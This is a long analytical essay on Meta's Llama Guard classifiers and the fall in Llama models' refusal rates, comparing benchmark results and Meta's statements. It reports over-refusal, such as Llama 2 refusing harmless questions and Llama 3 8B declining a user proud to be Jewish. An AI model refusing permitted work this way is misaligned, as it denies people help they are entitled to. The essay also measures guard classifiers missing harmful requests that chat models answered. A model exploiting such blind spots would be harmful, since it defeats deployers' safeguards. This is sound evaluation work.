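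| Guard | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |

All four guards did worse on the harmful requests that chat models missed, and Llama Guard 3 did worst by far. It caught 94% of the same requests when they were worded most plainly. According to Karne, guards and chat models both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to overlook the same requests.

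No pair of guards did better than the best single guard when Karne flagged a request if either guard did and held the total rate of false alarms at 1%. This fits Meta's results for Llama 3, where using Llama Guard on both prompts and replies left more violations than if the two checks' errors had been independent.

Gemma and Llama Guard come from different companies, so models can share this weakness without a common origin. A guard and a chat model that start from the same pretrained weights might share further weaknesses. This applies to deployers who use Llama Guard 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta built the guard from that model.

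Karne tested one guard with a chat model from the same family, though not Meta's. With Qwen3 32B as the chat model, Qwen3Guard caught refused requests 1.4 times as often as answered ones, down from 2.1 times with Gemma. Llama Guard 3's ratio also fell, from 6.4 to 3.4. So Qwen3Guard showed no extra weakness with a chat model from its own family. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3 answered 482 of the requests and Gemma only 340, so the guards were tested on different sets.

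The medical study used Llama Guard 3 1B to screen questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The guard blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, which left few on which both models could fail.

To isolate the effect of model family, researchers would have to train guards from two base models on the same data and pair each guard with chat models from both families. Neither study did this, so no one appears to have measured whether Llama Guard shares particular blind spots with Llama chat models.

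### Judging a guard that is meant to be adapted

Meta can reasonably answer many of these results by pointing out that it presents Llama Guard as one layer among several and tells developers to adapt it to each application. A school wouldn't rely on the default categories to enforce its academic honesty rules, and a low score on those rules doesn't show how Llama Guard would perform after the school rewrote the policy.

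This reply's argument about layers holds if the chat model refuses what the guard misses, but Karne found that the two models' misses overlap. The argument about adaptation is stronger, because several of these tests probably underestimate what a careful deployer could achieve. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test based on African policies, groups Llama Guard 3 8B with static, English-only guards, although the model supports eight languages and developers can edit its policy. Llama Guard's scores on this test are modest even in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard reaches 97.3.

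Adapting Llama Guard takes more work than Meta implies. Llama Guard 3's standard template contains the model's 14 categories and has no field for a different policy, according to *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a study of how well models apply regulatory rules. The researchers had to bypass the template and build the prompt themselves.

Newer guards make this step easier. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published in August 2026, describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. Mistral trained it on pairs of very similar policies so that it would learn to apply their exact wording. Mistral reports that the guard matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size, but none of the independent comparisons above includes it.

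Further training can change a guard more than a new prompt can. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests worded in several ways, it caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. Llama Guard 3 benefited similarly. But Qwen3Guard also flagged 9% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4%.

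## How Llama 3 and Llama 4 came to refuse less by default

When a harmful request gets past the guard classifiers, the only remaining safeguard is the chat model's own refusal, and Meta has trained its models to refuse less often since Llama 2. On one public set of difficult but harmless prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 96% in Llama 2 to 3% in Llama 3.1. Between the same two versions, the share of harmful prompts it accepted rose from 0.3% to 30%. For Llama 4, Meta focused on political and social topics, and it reports that refusals on them fell from 7% to below 2%.

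These figures describe three kinds of loosening. Some models now answer harmless questions they used to refuse by mistake, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Some now discuss subjects they used to avoid, such as the case for and against gun control, which reflects a choice about what a chatbot should do. Others have become less safe because they now help with harmful requests, such as writing a threatening letter. Independent tests clearly show fewer mistaken refusals, but also show the larger Llama 3 models accepting more harmful requests. The figures for contested topics are Meta's own.

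### Llama 2's mistaken refusals

As Meta added safety examples to Llama 2's training data before release, it saw the model decline more harmless prompts. Meta put the false refusal rate at about 0.05% on its helpfulness tests and much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". *Llama We Doing This Again*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false". The disagreement may be due to the choice of prompts. People trying out a new model often probe its limits, so they would see refusals far more often than once in 2,000 prompts, which is what a rate of 0.05% means.

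In April 2024, Meta acknowledged developers' complaints that its models refused questions like "How do I kill a computer program?" It blamed the tendency of language models to over-generalise.

Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful ones for contrast, then labelled each reply by hand as an answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. In one partial refusal, Llama 2 was asked about killing time at the airport and first declined to promote harmful activities, then suggested some ways to pass the time.

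Llama 2 70B was tested with and without the system prompt that Meta originally supplied. A system prompt is standing instructions that a developer's software places before the conversation. In its prompt, Meta told the model to be respectful and avoid harmful, unethical or toxic content.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
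| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

With the original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that had an obviously harmless setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. It also wouldn't say where Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, had his office. Without the prompt, the same model fully refused 35 of the 250 harmless questions, compared with 95 with it. Removing the prompt did little to reduce safety on XSTest, as neither version fully answered any of the harmful prompts.

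Meta then stopped using the prompt by default, a change Röttger and colleagues attribute to their early results and other criticism. Meta therefore first reduced Llama's refusals by removing the default prompt, without changing the weights.

With the prompt deleted, Llama 2 still fully refused more than twice as many harmless requests as GPT-4, which refused just as many harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, so the model learned to react to the word instead of the whole question. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the training data. One of the remedies they suggested was training on pairs of prompts that look alike but need different responses.

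### How Meta trained Llama 3 to tell similar prompts apart

For Llama 3, Meta collected borderline prompts alongside adversarial ones and trained the model to reduce both the violation rate (VR) and the false refusal rate (FRR).

Meta used these prompts first in supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. Like the altered policies in Llama Guard's training, they keep the model from relying on a shortcut. If some prompts containing "kill" are refused and others answered, the model can't get them all right by reacting to the word alone.

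The ratio of adversarial to borderline examples affects the result. In a simplified calculation, suppose a model correctly recognises a share *d* of such prompts and can't tell the others apart. If a share *a* of the training examples for these look-alike prompts are refusals, the model will refuse the prompts it can't tell apart about that often. The two error rates are then:

$$\text{FRR} = (1 - d) \times a \qquad \text{VR} = (1 - d) \times (1 - a)$$

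With *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8, the false refusal rate is 8% and the violation rate is 2%. More borderline examples would lower *a*, which reduces false refusals but increases violations. Lowering both requires a higher *d*, which means distinguishing the prompts better. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas and says this balance kept false refusals to a minimum, but it doesn't state the ratios.

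The calculation also suggests why small models are harder to train. If *d* is only 0.5, the same training examples give an FRR of 40% and a VR of 10%. Lowering the VR to 2% again requires raising *a* to 0.96, which increases the FRR to 48%. Meta found a similar pattern when it varied the ratio of safety data to helpfulness data. Its 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70B model to reach comparable safety, and the 70B model balanced the two error rates better. Meta therefore used a different mixture for each size.

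After supervised fine-tuning, Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and teaches it to make the preferred reply more likely than the other. Meta included both adversarial and borderline prompts, so the preferred reply could be a refusal for one prompt and a full answer for a similar-looking one.

DPO worked particularly well when the two replies in a pair had nearly orthogonal embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and nearly orthogonal embeddings have almost no similarity. A refusal paired with a detailed answer would probably meet that condition better than two differently worded refusals.

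Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity. The human-written examples from its suppliers contained errors, especially where a policy was subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check them. It also used language models to generate more adversarial prompts. Safety training in English didn't carry over well to other languages, so Meta added adversarial and borderline examples for each language while monitoring how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it refused safe requests.

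Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals. It rewrote older training examples to match, partly with a language model and partly by hand, and used a classifier to check the results. In principle, this makes refusals friendlier without changing how often the model refuses.

### How far mistaken refusals fell

*OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) provides the broadest comparison across Llama versions. It used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models, including Llama 3 70B, then voted on which rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, a separate set of harmful ones, and a difficult set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* tested every model without a system prompt, so the results reflect the models' trained defaults.

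| Model | Difficult harmless prompts refused | All 80,000 harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.4% | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 2.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | Not reported | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | Not reported | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | Not reported | 21.0% |

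The drop from 96% to 3% probably exaggerates the improvement. The difficult set contains only prompts that some models had already refused, which raises the refusal rate of any model used to select them. Llama 3.1 probably wasn't one of those models, because it came out two months after the first version of the benchmark. The full set of 80,000 prompts avoids this problem, and the 70B model's refusal rate on it still fell by about 84%, from 13.9% in Llama 2 to 2.2% in Llama 3.

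Some of that reduction may come from Meta's work on tone. For the full set, Cui and colleagues identified refusals by typical opening phrases, including "It's important to note", so an answer that began with a short lecture could count as a refusal. When they used GPT-4 instead to check a sample of Llama 3 70B's replies, the refusal rate differed by only 1.2 percentage points, so the effect on that model was small.

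Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, should have been rejected as harmful. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the difficult set may contain a larger share of them. A model that answers 97% of that set may therefore be answering some prompts it should refuse.

Smaller models refused much more often, as Meta's findings on training would predict. Llama 3 8B refused almost twice as many of the difficult harmless prompts as the 70B model, and Llama 3.1 8B refused ten times as many. But small models can also improve. In *aiXamine* (2025), an evaluation of several aspects of model safety, Llama 3.2 3B scored 94.2 out of 100 for answering harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 73.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its overall score for avoiding false refusals was 93.8, close to GPT-4o's 94.4.

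*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 4 Scout refused 0.32% of English OR-Bench prompts and 1.64% of Spanish ones, the highest rate among the six languages tested. Google's Gemma 3 27B also refused 0.32% in English, so Meta's low rate was not unusual by 2025. The Scout result isn't directly comparable with the table above, because the two studies may have used different samples of prompts.

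Not every test shows an improvement. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people. Refusals of the harmless statements rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

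Llama 2 made the same mistake with "kill", but here the trigger is the name of a group. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behaviour is stable across versions of a model family. For Llama, they base this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts about social groups. OR-Bench shows large changes in models of the same size on a wider range of subjects, so the conclusion is probably too broad.

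### Political and social topics in Llama 4

Meta continued this work with Llama 4. According to the model card (Meta, 2025), the company put a strong emphasis on refusing fewer harmless prompts, again using both borderline and adversarial examples. It also tried to remove "preachy and overly moralizing language" and make the model better at adopting whatever tone a developer asks for.

According to Meta's launch announcement, Llama 3.3 refused 7% of prompts on debated political and social topics, and Llama 4 refused less than 2%. Llama 3.3 already answered most of these prompts, so users might not notice the difference in most conversations. It would matter more to someone whose views were among those the older model declined to discuss.

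Meta addressed that concern by measuring unequal refusals. A model refuses unequally if, for example, it writes an essay in favour of higher immigration but refuses to write one against it. Meta reports that the proportion of unequal refusals is below 1% for Llama 4 but doesn't give a figure for Llama 3.3, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Refusing less would by itself bring some improvement, because a model that refuses nothing can't refuse unequally.

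Meta also tested the models' answers and found that Llama 4 gave ones with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Meta says that all leading language models have historically leaned left, and attributes this to the text available on the internet. The announcement omits the test questions and the rate of strongly leaning answers for each model, so the comparison with Grok shows little about how balanced Llama 4 is.

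Refusing to discuss a contested topic can also be a mistake. If a student asks for the main arguments on each side of the abortion debate, a chatbot can easily give a safe and helpful answer, so declining would be a false refusal under Meta's definition. Whether it should write a persuasive essay for one side is harder to settle. In April 2024, Meta wanted its own assistant to summarise the relevant views on debated issues, but to answer the specific question if someone asked about only one side. Llama 4's model card puts more weight on freedom of expression and on answering people "without inserting unnecessary judgment".

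### What Llama 4's suggested system prompt changes

Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4 is almost the opposite of the one it dropped from Llama 2, which told the model always to be respectful. The Llama 4 prompt tells the model never to lecture people about being nicer or more inclusive, and says it needn't be respectful when a user asks it to say something rude. It also allows the model to write an essay or tweet from whatever perspective the user requests, and tells it to avoid phrases that suggest moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to" and "Remember…".

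In Meta's *Llama 4* documentation, the prompt ends with an instruction not to refuse political prompts. In the model card's version, the instruction also covers social issues.

Most of these instructions concern tone and contested topics, and none asks the model to help with crimes, weapons or self-harm. The line about rudeness comes closest to permitting harm, because it covers both a rude poem about an unreliable car and an insulting message to send to a classmate. In the second case, recognising harassment depends on the model's training. The list of banned phrases could also discourage useful warnings. It includes "it's important to", which can introduce a lecture but also advice to open a window when using a strong cleaning product.

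None of this is part of Llama 4's default behaviour; a developer has to add it. Meta calls the prompt a basic template to customise, and a developer could instead tell the model to avoid politics altogether.

Meta's figures for political refusals are harder to interpret because the prompt is optional and the announcement doesn't say whether the tests used it. If they did, some of the fall from 7% to below 2% may have come from telling the model not to refuse. To separate the effects of training from those of the prompt, a tester would have to run the same questions through Llama 4 with and without it. Röttger and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama 2 and found that its prompt alone changed the rate of full refusals by 24 percentage points.

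The prompt's instruction not to lecture is weak evidence that the model still tended to lecture after training. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, observed that system prompts like this sometimes reveal behavioural problems left over from training. Meta also says that a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and preachy language, which suggests that it didn't expect training to have removed them completely. But Meta may have included the instructions as a precaution.

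### Whether the models also comply with more harmful requests

OR-Bench provides the clearest evidence that Meta's newer models also accept more harmful prompts. Llama 2 70B accepted 0.3% of the benchmark's harmful prompts, Llama 3 70B accepted 21.3% and Llama 3.1 70B accepted 30%. Cui and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the newer models reject fewer safe prompts but answer more toxic ones.

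The increase varied by type of harm. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 68.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, 41% of those about deception and 26% of those about illegal activity, but only 2.2% of those about self-harm. Companies' policies on sexual content differ, and GPT-4o accepted 46.8% of the same sexual prompts. But sexual content doesn't account for the whole increase. Across the other nine categories, Llama 3.1 70B's average acceptance rate was about 26%, compared with 0.3% for Llama 2 70B.

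Refusals fell partly because the models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 405B accepted about as many harmful prompts as Llama 3 70B (21.0% compared with 21.3%) but refused only 6% of the difficult harmless ones, compared with 37.7%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 38 percentage points fewer of the difficult harmless prompts than Llama 3 8B and accepted only four points more of the harmful ones. In the 70B model, refusals of difficult harmless prompts fell by 35 points, but acceptance of harmful ones rose by nearly nine. GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the difficult harmless prompts and accepted 15.1% of the harmful ones, so a model could have a low rate of false refusals without accepting as many harmful prompts as Llama 3.1 70B did.

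However, a model can accept a harmful prompt without giving a harmful reply. If a user asks how to deceive an elderly relative and the model explains how to protect relatives from fraud, it has neither refused nor helped with the deception. OR-Bench's acceptance rate measures how often a model accepts prompts, while a violation rate (VR) measures how often its replies break a policy.

Al Hasan and Biswas made that distinction by having language models label each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. On OR-Bench, they found that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful prompts, whereas Cui and colleagues found that it accepted 5%. If both studies used the same harmful prompts, most of the accepted ones received a safe answer. The main judge for this result was Llama 3.3 70B, whose standards for what is safe may overlap with those of the tested model. Al Hasan and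 Biswas also found that their two judges mostly agreed about refusals but often disagreed about harmful answers.

The same distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction between the studies. Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers across 21 models. A model that refuses readily does so on both kinds of prompt. But when a model answers, the harm depends on what it writes, and some models that seldom refuse still write safe answers.

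There is little evidence that small Llama models began producing more hateful output. On ToxiGen, the rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. On OR-Bench, none of the 7B or 8B models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 accepted any of its hateful prompts. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 24% of them, so the small models' results are not good evidence that the larger one is safe.

Llama 3 still refused plainly harmful requests more often. The 70B model accepted only 3.3% of the prompts in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, compared with 21.3% in OR-Bench. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes RefusalBench, a test of 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where the test rewards refusing. Although Llama 3.1 refused much less than Llama 2, its 405B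 model scored 21.7, close to GPT-4o at 17.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.2, and well below Grok 4 at 51.3.

It is less clear whether Llama 4 went further. The Scout result covers only harmless prompts, and a model could reach a refusal rate of 0.32% either by judging prompts well or by answering nearly everything. Meta also tested Llama 4 with adversarial prompts, but in its tests of common uses such as chatbots, Llama Guard 3 filtered both the prompts and the replies. A deployer can't learn from those tests how often Llama 4 complies with harmful requests without that filter.

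## Whether the classifiers made the looser defaults possible

Llama 3, Meta's first chat model trained to refuse far less, came out four months after Llama Guard. The classifier made the looser model possible only if three things are true: refusing less makes a model less safe, a separate classifier can make up for the lost safety, and Meta loosened its models because it had a classifier.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that the classifiers made the looser defaults possible. The larger Llama models became more willing to help with harmful requests, and Llama Guard can catch some of the results. But it covers almost none of the changes involving political opinions, rudeness or preachy language, and Meta doesn't mention it when explaining the lower refusal rates. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the tools let Meta leave stricter limits to the deployers who want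 them.

### Whether refusing less makes a model less safe

Meta calls a trade-off between helpfulness and alignment "likely unavoidable" in its Llama 3 model card, on Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3 70B Instruct* page. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes the trade-off as well documented, citing studies in which safety training led models to reject safe prompts.

Those studies show that making a model safer can make it refuse too much. The claim about Llama needs the reverse, and better training can break that link by lowering both error rates. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates on OR-Bench:

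| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.32% | 0% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell by two thirds, and the change in unsafe answers was well within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B does seem to trade safety for fewer refusals, with the fewest false refusals of the Llama models and the most unsafe answers. But Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which is about the same size, refused harmless prompts almost as rarely and gave no unsafe answers. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures. Llama 3.3 70B judged all the replies, including its own.

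In the largest comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each one. Across the models, the violation rate and the rate of refusing harmless instructions had a correlation of −0.099, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama 3.2 3B refused 57% of the harmless instructions, the most of any model, and still had a violation rate above 60%.

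Llama had the highest average violation rate of any family, at 80.7%. This rate is a poor guide to how Llama behaves in a chat, because the robot task requires structured commands and safety training often transfers poorly to that format. The Llama models in the study were also relatively old. Once Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date among the open-weight models, they found no remaining difference between families.

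Within a single company's models, however, they found a trade-off. Among seven Claude models, those with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with a correlation of −0.893. For seven Gemini models, the correlation was −0.821. These samples are small, but comparing versions from one developer is closer to Meta's situation than comparing models from different companies.

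The simplified calculation used earlier for Llama 3's training shows how both findings can be true. When the model recognised a share *d* = 0.9 of difficult prompts and refused a share *a* = 0.8 of the rest, the FRR was 8% and the VR was 2%. Suppose better training raises *d* to 0.95 and the developer lowers *a* to 0.6:

$$\text{FRR} = 0.05 \times 0.6 = 3\% \qquad \text{VR} = 0.05 \times 0.4 = 2\%$$

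The new model refuses much less than the old one and is no less safe. But if the developer had left *a* at 0.8, the FRR would have been 4% and the VR only 1%. The developer used part of the improvement to reduce refusals instead of reducing violations further. Companies differ in both *d* and *a*, so a comparison between them may not show the trade-off even though each company faces it.

A developer with a guard classifier might reasonably choose a lower *a*, so the claim about Llama could be true even for models whose violation rate never rose.

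### What Llama Guard can catch

The classifier can compensate for a looser model only if its policy covers what the model now does. The table compares the main changes with Llama Guard 4's default categories, as NVIDIA reproduces them.

| What newer models do more readily, or may do when asked | Closest category | Whether the category covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to kill a frozen program | None | No, and there is no harm to catch |
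| Argue for or against gun control | Elections | No, it covers only false information about electoral systems and voting |
| Answer without moralising | None | No |
| Write a rude poem about a car | Hate | No, it covers only attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion |
| Write an insulting message to a classmate | Hate; non-violent crimes | Only if it attacks such a characteristic, or threatens or intimidates |
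| Write erotica | Sexual content | Yes |
| Help with a scam | Non-violent crimes | Yes |

Under this policy, an essay in favour of banning guns is safe, but a reply that gives the wrong date for an election is unsafe. So is a damaging falsehood about a living politician, which counts as defamation. Meta never said Llama 4 should be freer to produce either kind of unsafe reply.

There is a little overlap, because the longer policy in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also forbids content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Llama Guard could therefore flag an essay against immigration that relied on a stereotype, but an essay that took the same position without one should pass.

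Llama Guard therefore can't be what made it safe to answer more political questions, so if Meta thought those answers were acceptable, it must have had another reason. Llama Guard can't be what made the less preachy tone safe either, because a model that stops lecturing people doesn't create a hazard for a filter to catch.

A deployer can write a new category, such as one that forbids partisan essays in a school's homework helper, but Llama Guard may not enforce it well. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it missed most violations of rules about education and hiring.

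The classifier is more relevant to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 70B accepts 30% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, while Llama 2 70B accepts 0.3%. To match Llama 2's rate, a guard would have to stop 99% of the harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 accepts. With the 86% reduction that Meta measured for both filters in English, 4.2% of the prompts would still get through, 14 times Llama 2's rate without a filter.

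This is only a rough estimate, because many accepted prompts receive a safe answer and Meta measured the 86% on a different model and test. The true reduction could also be much smaller, since Karne found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the harmful requests that Google's Gemma answered. The classifier can recover some of the lost safety, but there is no good evidence that it recovers all of it.

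If Meta was relying on Llama Guard, it might have loosened the model most in the categories where the guard works best. The results fit that pattern. Llama 3.1 70B accepted far more of the harmful sexual prompts than of the self-harm prompts, and in Meta's test Llama Guard removed all of the sexual content violations but only 62% of the self-harm ones. But Meta may consider erotica less dangerous than encouraging suicide. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't depend on Llama Guard, also accepted nearly half of the sexual prompts.

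### The reasons Meta has given

Reports of a looser Llama 3 appeared two months before its release. According to The Information, Meta's senior leaders and some of its researchers thought Llama 2 had become too "safe" and its answers to contentious questions were unhelpful. Meta declined to comment. Reuters' *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* (2024) relayed the report that researchers were trying to "loosen up" the new model so that it would at least give some context on controversial questions.

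Llama Guard had been available for more than two months by then, so the timing fits the claim. But the reported motive for the change was that Llama 2 was unhelpful. The Decoder's *Metas Llama 3 is set to release in July* adds that Meta had made Llama 2 cautious to avoid a public relations disaster. If so, Meta could have loosened Llama 3 without a classifier, by becoming more willing to risk bad publicity.

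When Llama 3 came out, Meta attributed the drop in false refusals to better fine-tuning and to high-quality examples of small differences in language. It described Llama Guard 2 separately, as an extra layer for developers. In the model card on Hugging Face, Meta also argued that refusing too often can be harmful in some contexts, which is a reason to reduce refusals even without a guard. For example, someone who asks how to respond to an overdose could be worse off if the model refuses.

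Meta's account of Llama 4 is similar. Meta presented the fall in political refusals as part of its work on removing bias, which aimed to produce a model that can explain both sides of an issue without judging the user. It covered Llama Guard in a different part of the announcement and did not link it to the fall in refusals.

The best textual evidence for a connection is in Meta's model card for Llama 4, which Microsoft reproduces in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Meta writes that large language models aren't designed to be deployed in isolation, and that system protections are "key to achieving the right helpfulness-safety alignment". It used almost the same words in its July 2024 card for Llama 3.1, which NVIDIA reproduces.

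This could mean that Meta chose how often the model refuses on the assumption that a guard would run alongside it, or it could be ordinary advice to deployers, who have to find the right balance for their own products. The second reading fits the surrounding text better, because the passage then lists tools that developers should install. Meta also doesn't mention Llama Guard when it explains, in the same card, how it reduced refusals.

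Meta's testing supports the claim more strongly than its wording does. Meta tested Llama 4 and Llama Guard 3 as a single system for common uses such as chatbots. Meta hasn't said what standard it applied, but if it used those results to decide whether the model was ready, the guard directly affected how many violations Meta would tolerate from the model itself.

Meta's tests of Llama 3 405B suggest that the classifiers did not make the looser defaults possible. Without Llama Guard, the model broke the policy less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts. If Meta had been counting on a filter to catch violations, it would have had less reason to accept those extra refusals.

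### The false refusals that a guard adds

Meta's own tests of Llama 3 showed that adding a guard increases refusals, which is a problem for the idea that Meta used one to reduce them.

The strategy could still work. In English, using both filters multiplied the FRR by 2.02. At that rate, a looser model with both filters still refuses less than the old model without them if its own FRR is less than about half the old model's. With only the output filter, which raised the FRR by a quarter, the looser model's own FRR has to be below 80% of the old model's. On OR-Bench's full set of harmless prompts, the 70B model's refusal rate fell by 84% from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which would be more than enough in either case.

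The calculation works less well for a very permissive model. A guard's false alarms don't become rarer just because the chat model answers more questions. If the chat model wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless prompts and the guard wrongly blocks a share *g* of the rest, the combined rate is:

$$\text{FRR}_{\text{system}} = f + (1 - f) \times g$$

Llama 4 Scout refused 0.32% of harmless English prompts in one study. If a guard blocked 2% of the harmless prompts that Scout accepted, the combined rate would be about 2.3%, and the guard would cause six out of every seven false refusals. The 2% is hypothetical and may be too low, since Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% of the safe replies in Meta's own English test.

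A deployer who enables all of the guard's default categories may therefore lose much of what Meta gained by training the model to refuse less. The benefit goes mainly to deployers who run the model without a guard or limit it to a few categories.

The choice of filter also affects usability. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares how often various defences lead models to refuse safe prompts, fully or partly. Conservative filtering often sacrificed usability for caution, while methods that check the reply, such as Llama Guard, balanced the two better. This agrees with Meta's results for Llama 3 and suggests that a permissive model works best with an output filter.

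### The version of the claim that holds up

A filter that can only block can make a product stricter, but it can't restore an answer that the chat model refused to write. Meta therefore has a good reason to prefer a permissive default if it wants one model to serve many kinds of deployers. A clinic that needs frank answers about drug doses can use a permissive model as it is, but would have to retrain a strict one. A company making a homework helper for children can add Llama Guard to the same permissive model.

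In the Llama 3 card on Hugging Face, Meta wrote that its models aren't designed to meet every developer's preferred level of safety out of the box, and that developers should add safety tools until they reach the right level for their use. In its July 2024 guide, Meta described the developer as being "in the driver seat". This position is easier to defend when developers can download a free classifier, which especially helps small companies that couldn't build their own.

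Prompting is an easier way to make a model stricter, but a less dependable one. Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to behave responsibly, both at the start of the prompt and after each instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Most models refused about as many harmless instructions as before, but MedGemma 4B went from refusing 7% of them to 96.3%.

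Even so, it is too strong to say that the classifiers made the looser defaults possible. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, before Llama Guard existed, and it refused almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts and less than a quarter of its harmful ones. A company could therefore release a permissive model without waiting for Meta's classifier. Deployers of Llama 2 could also already use other filters, including the Microsoft service that Meta recommended in its first guide.

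The remaining claim also applies only to the harms that Llama Guard covers. A deployer who wants an assistant to avoid politics has to add a system prompt or a custom category.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Meta's internal launch criteria would be the most useful evidence. Suppose Meta required a violation rate of no more than 2% before releasing a model. If Llama 3 had to meet that limit without Llama Guard, the classifier wasn't necessary for the looser default. If a model with a rate of 8% could pass because Llama Guard reduced it to 1.1%, the classifier made its release possible.

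Records of how Meta chose its training data could also show whether the team took the guard into account when it picked the mix of safety and helpfulness examples for Llama 3. It would help, too, to know whether Meta trained the version of Llama behind its own filtered assistant to refuse less than the version it released publicly.

Researchers outside Meta could partly test this using the public weights. They could give Llama 2, 3 and 4 the same harmful requests, sorted by Llama Guard's categories, and check whether compliance rose most in the categories where Llama Guard is most reliable. They would also need to test successive models from companies that don't release a guard. If those models became more compliant in the same categories, a shared view of which harms are less serious would explain the pattern better than Llama Guard does.

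## What remains when a deployer leaves the classifiers out

Someone who downloads a Llama instruct model gets the refusals Meta trained into the weights but no filter. Meta adds filters in its demonstration software and its own assistant, but Ollama, a popular program for running Llama at home, adds none. Nobody knows how many deployers install a filter themselves. Download counts and scans of public servers suggest that most people who run small models don't install one, but this evidence is weak because a filter can run where neither method would detect it.

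### What a download contains

A Llama download consists of the weights, some settings and code for running the model, and a licence. Visitors to Meta's Hugging Face page for *Llama 3.1 8B* must accept the licence and share their contact details before they can download the files. The page gives short commands for starting the model in several programs. For example, one command installs vLLM and a second starts a server that answers requests. None of the commands loads Llama Guard, which is a separate download.

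That page offers the pretrained model, which, unlike the instruct model, hasn't been trained in when to refuse. Meta releases it for developers whose products need their own policies. A developer who uses it without adding safeguards has neither a filter nor trained refusals.

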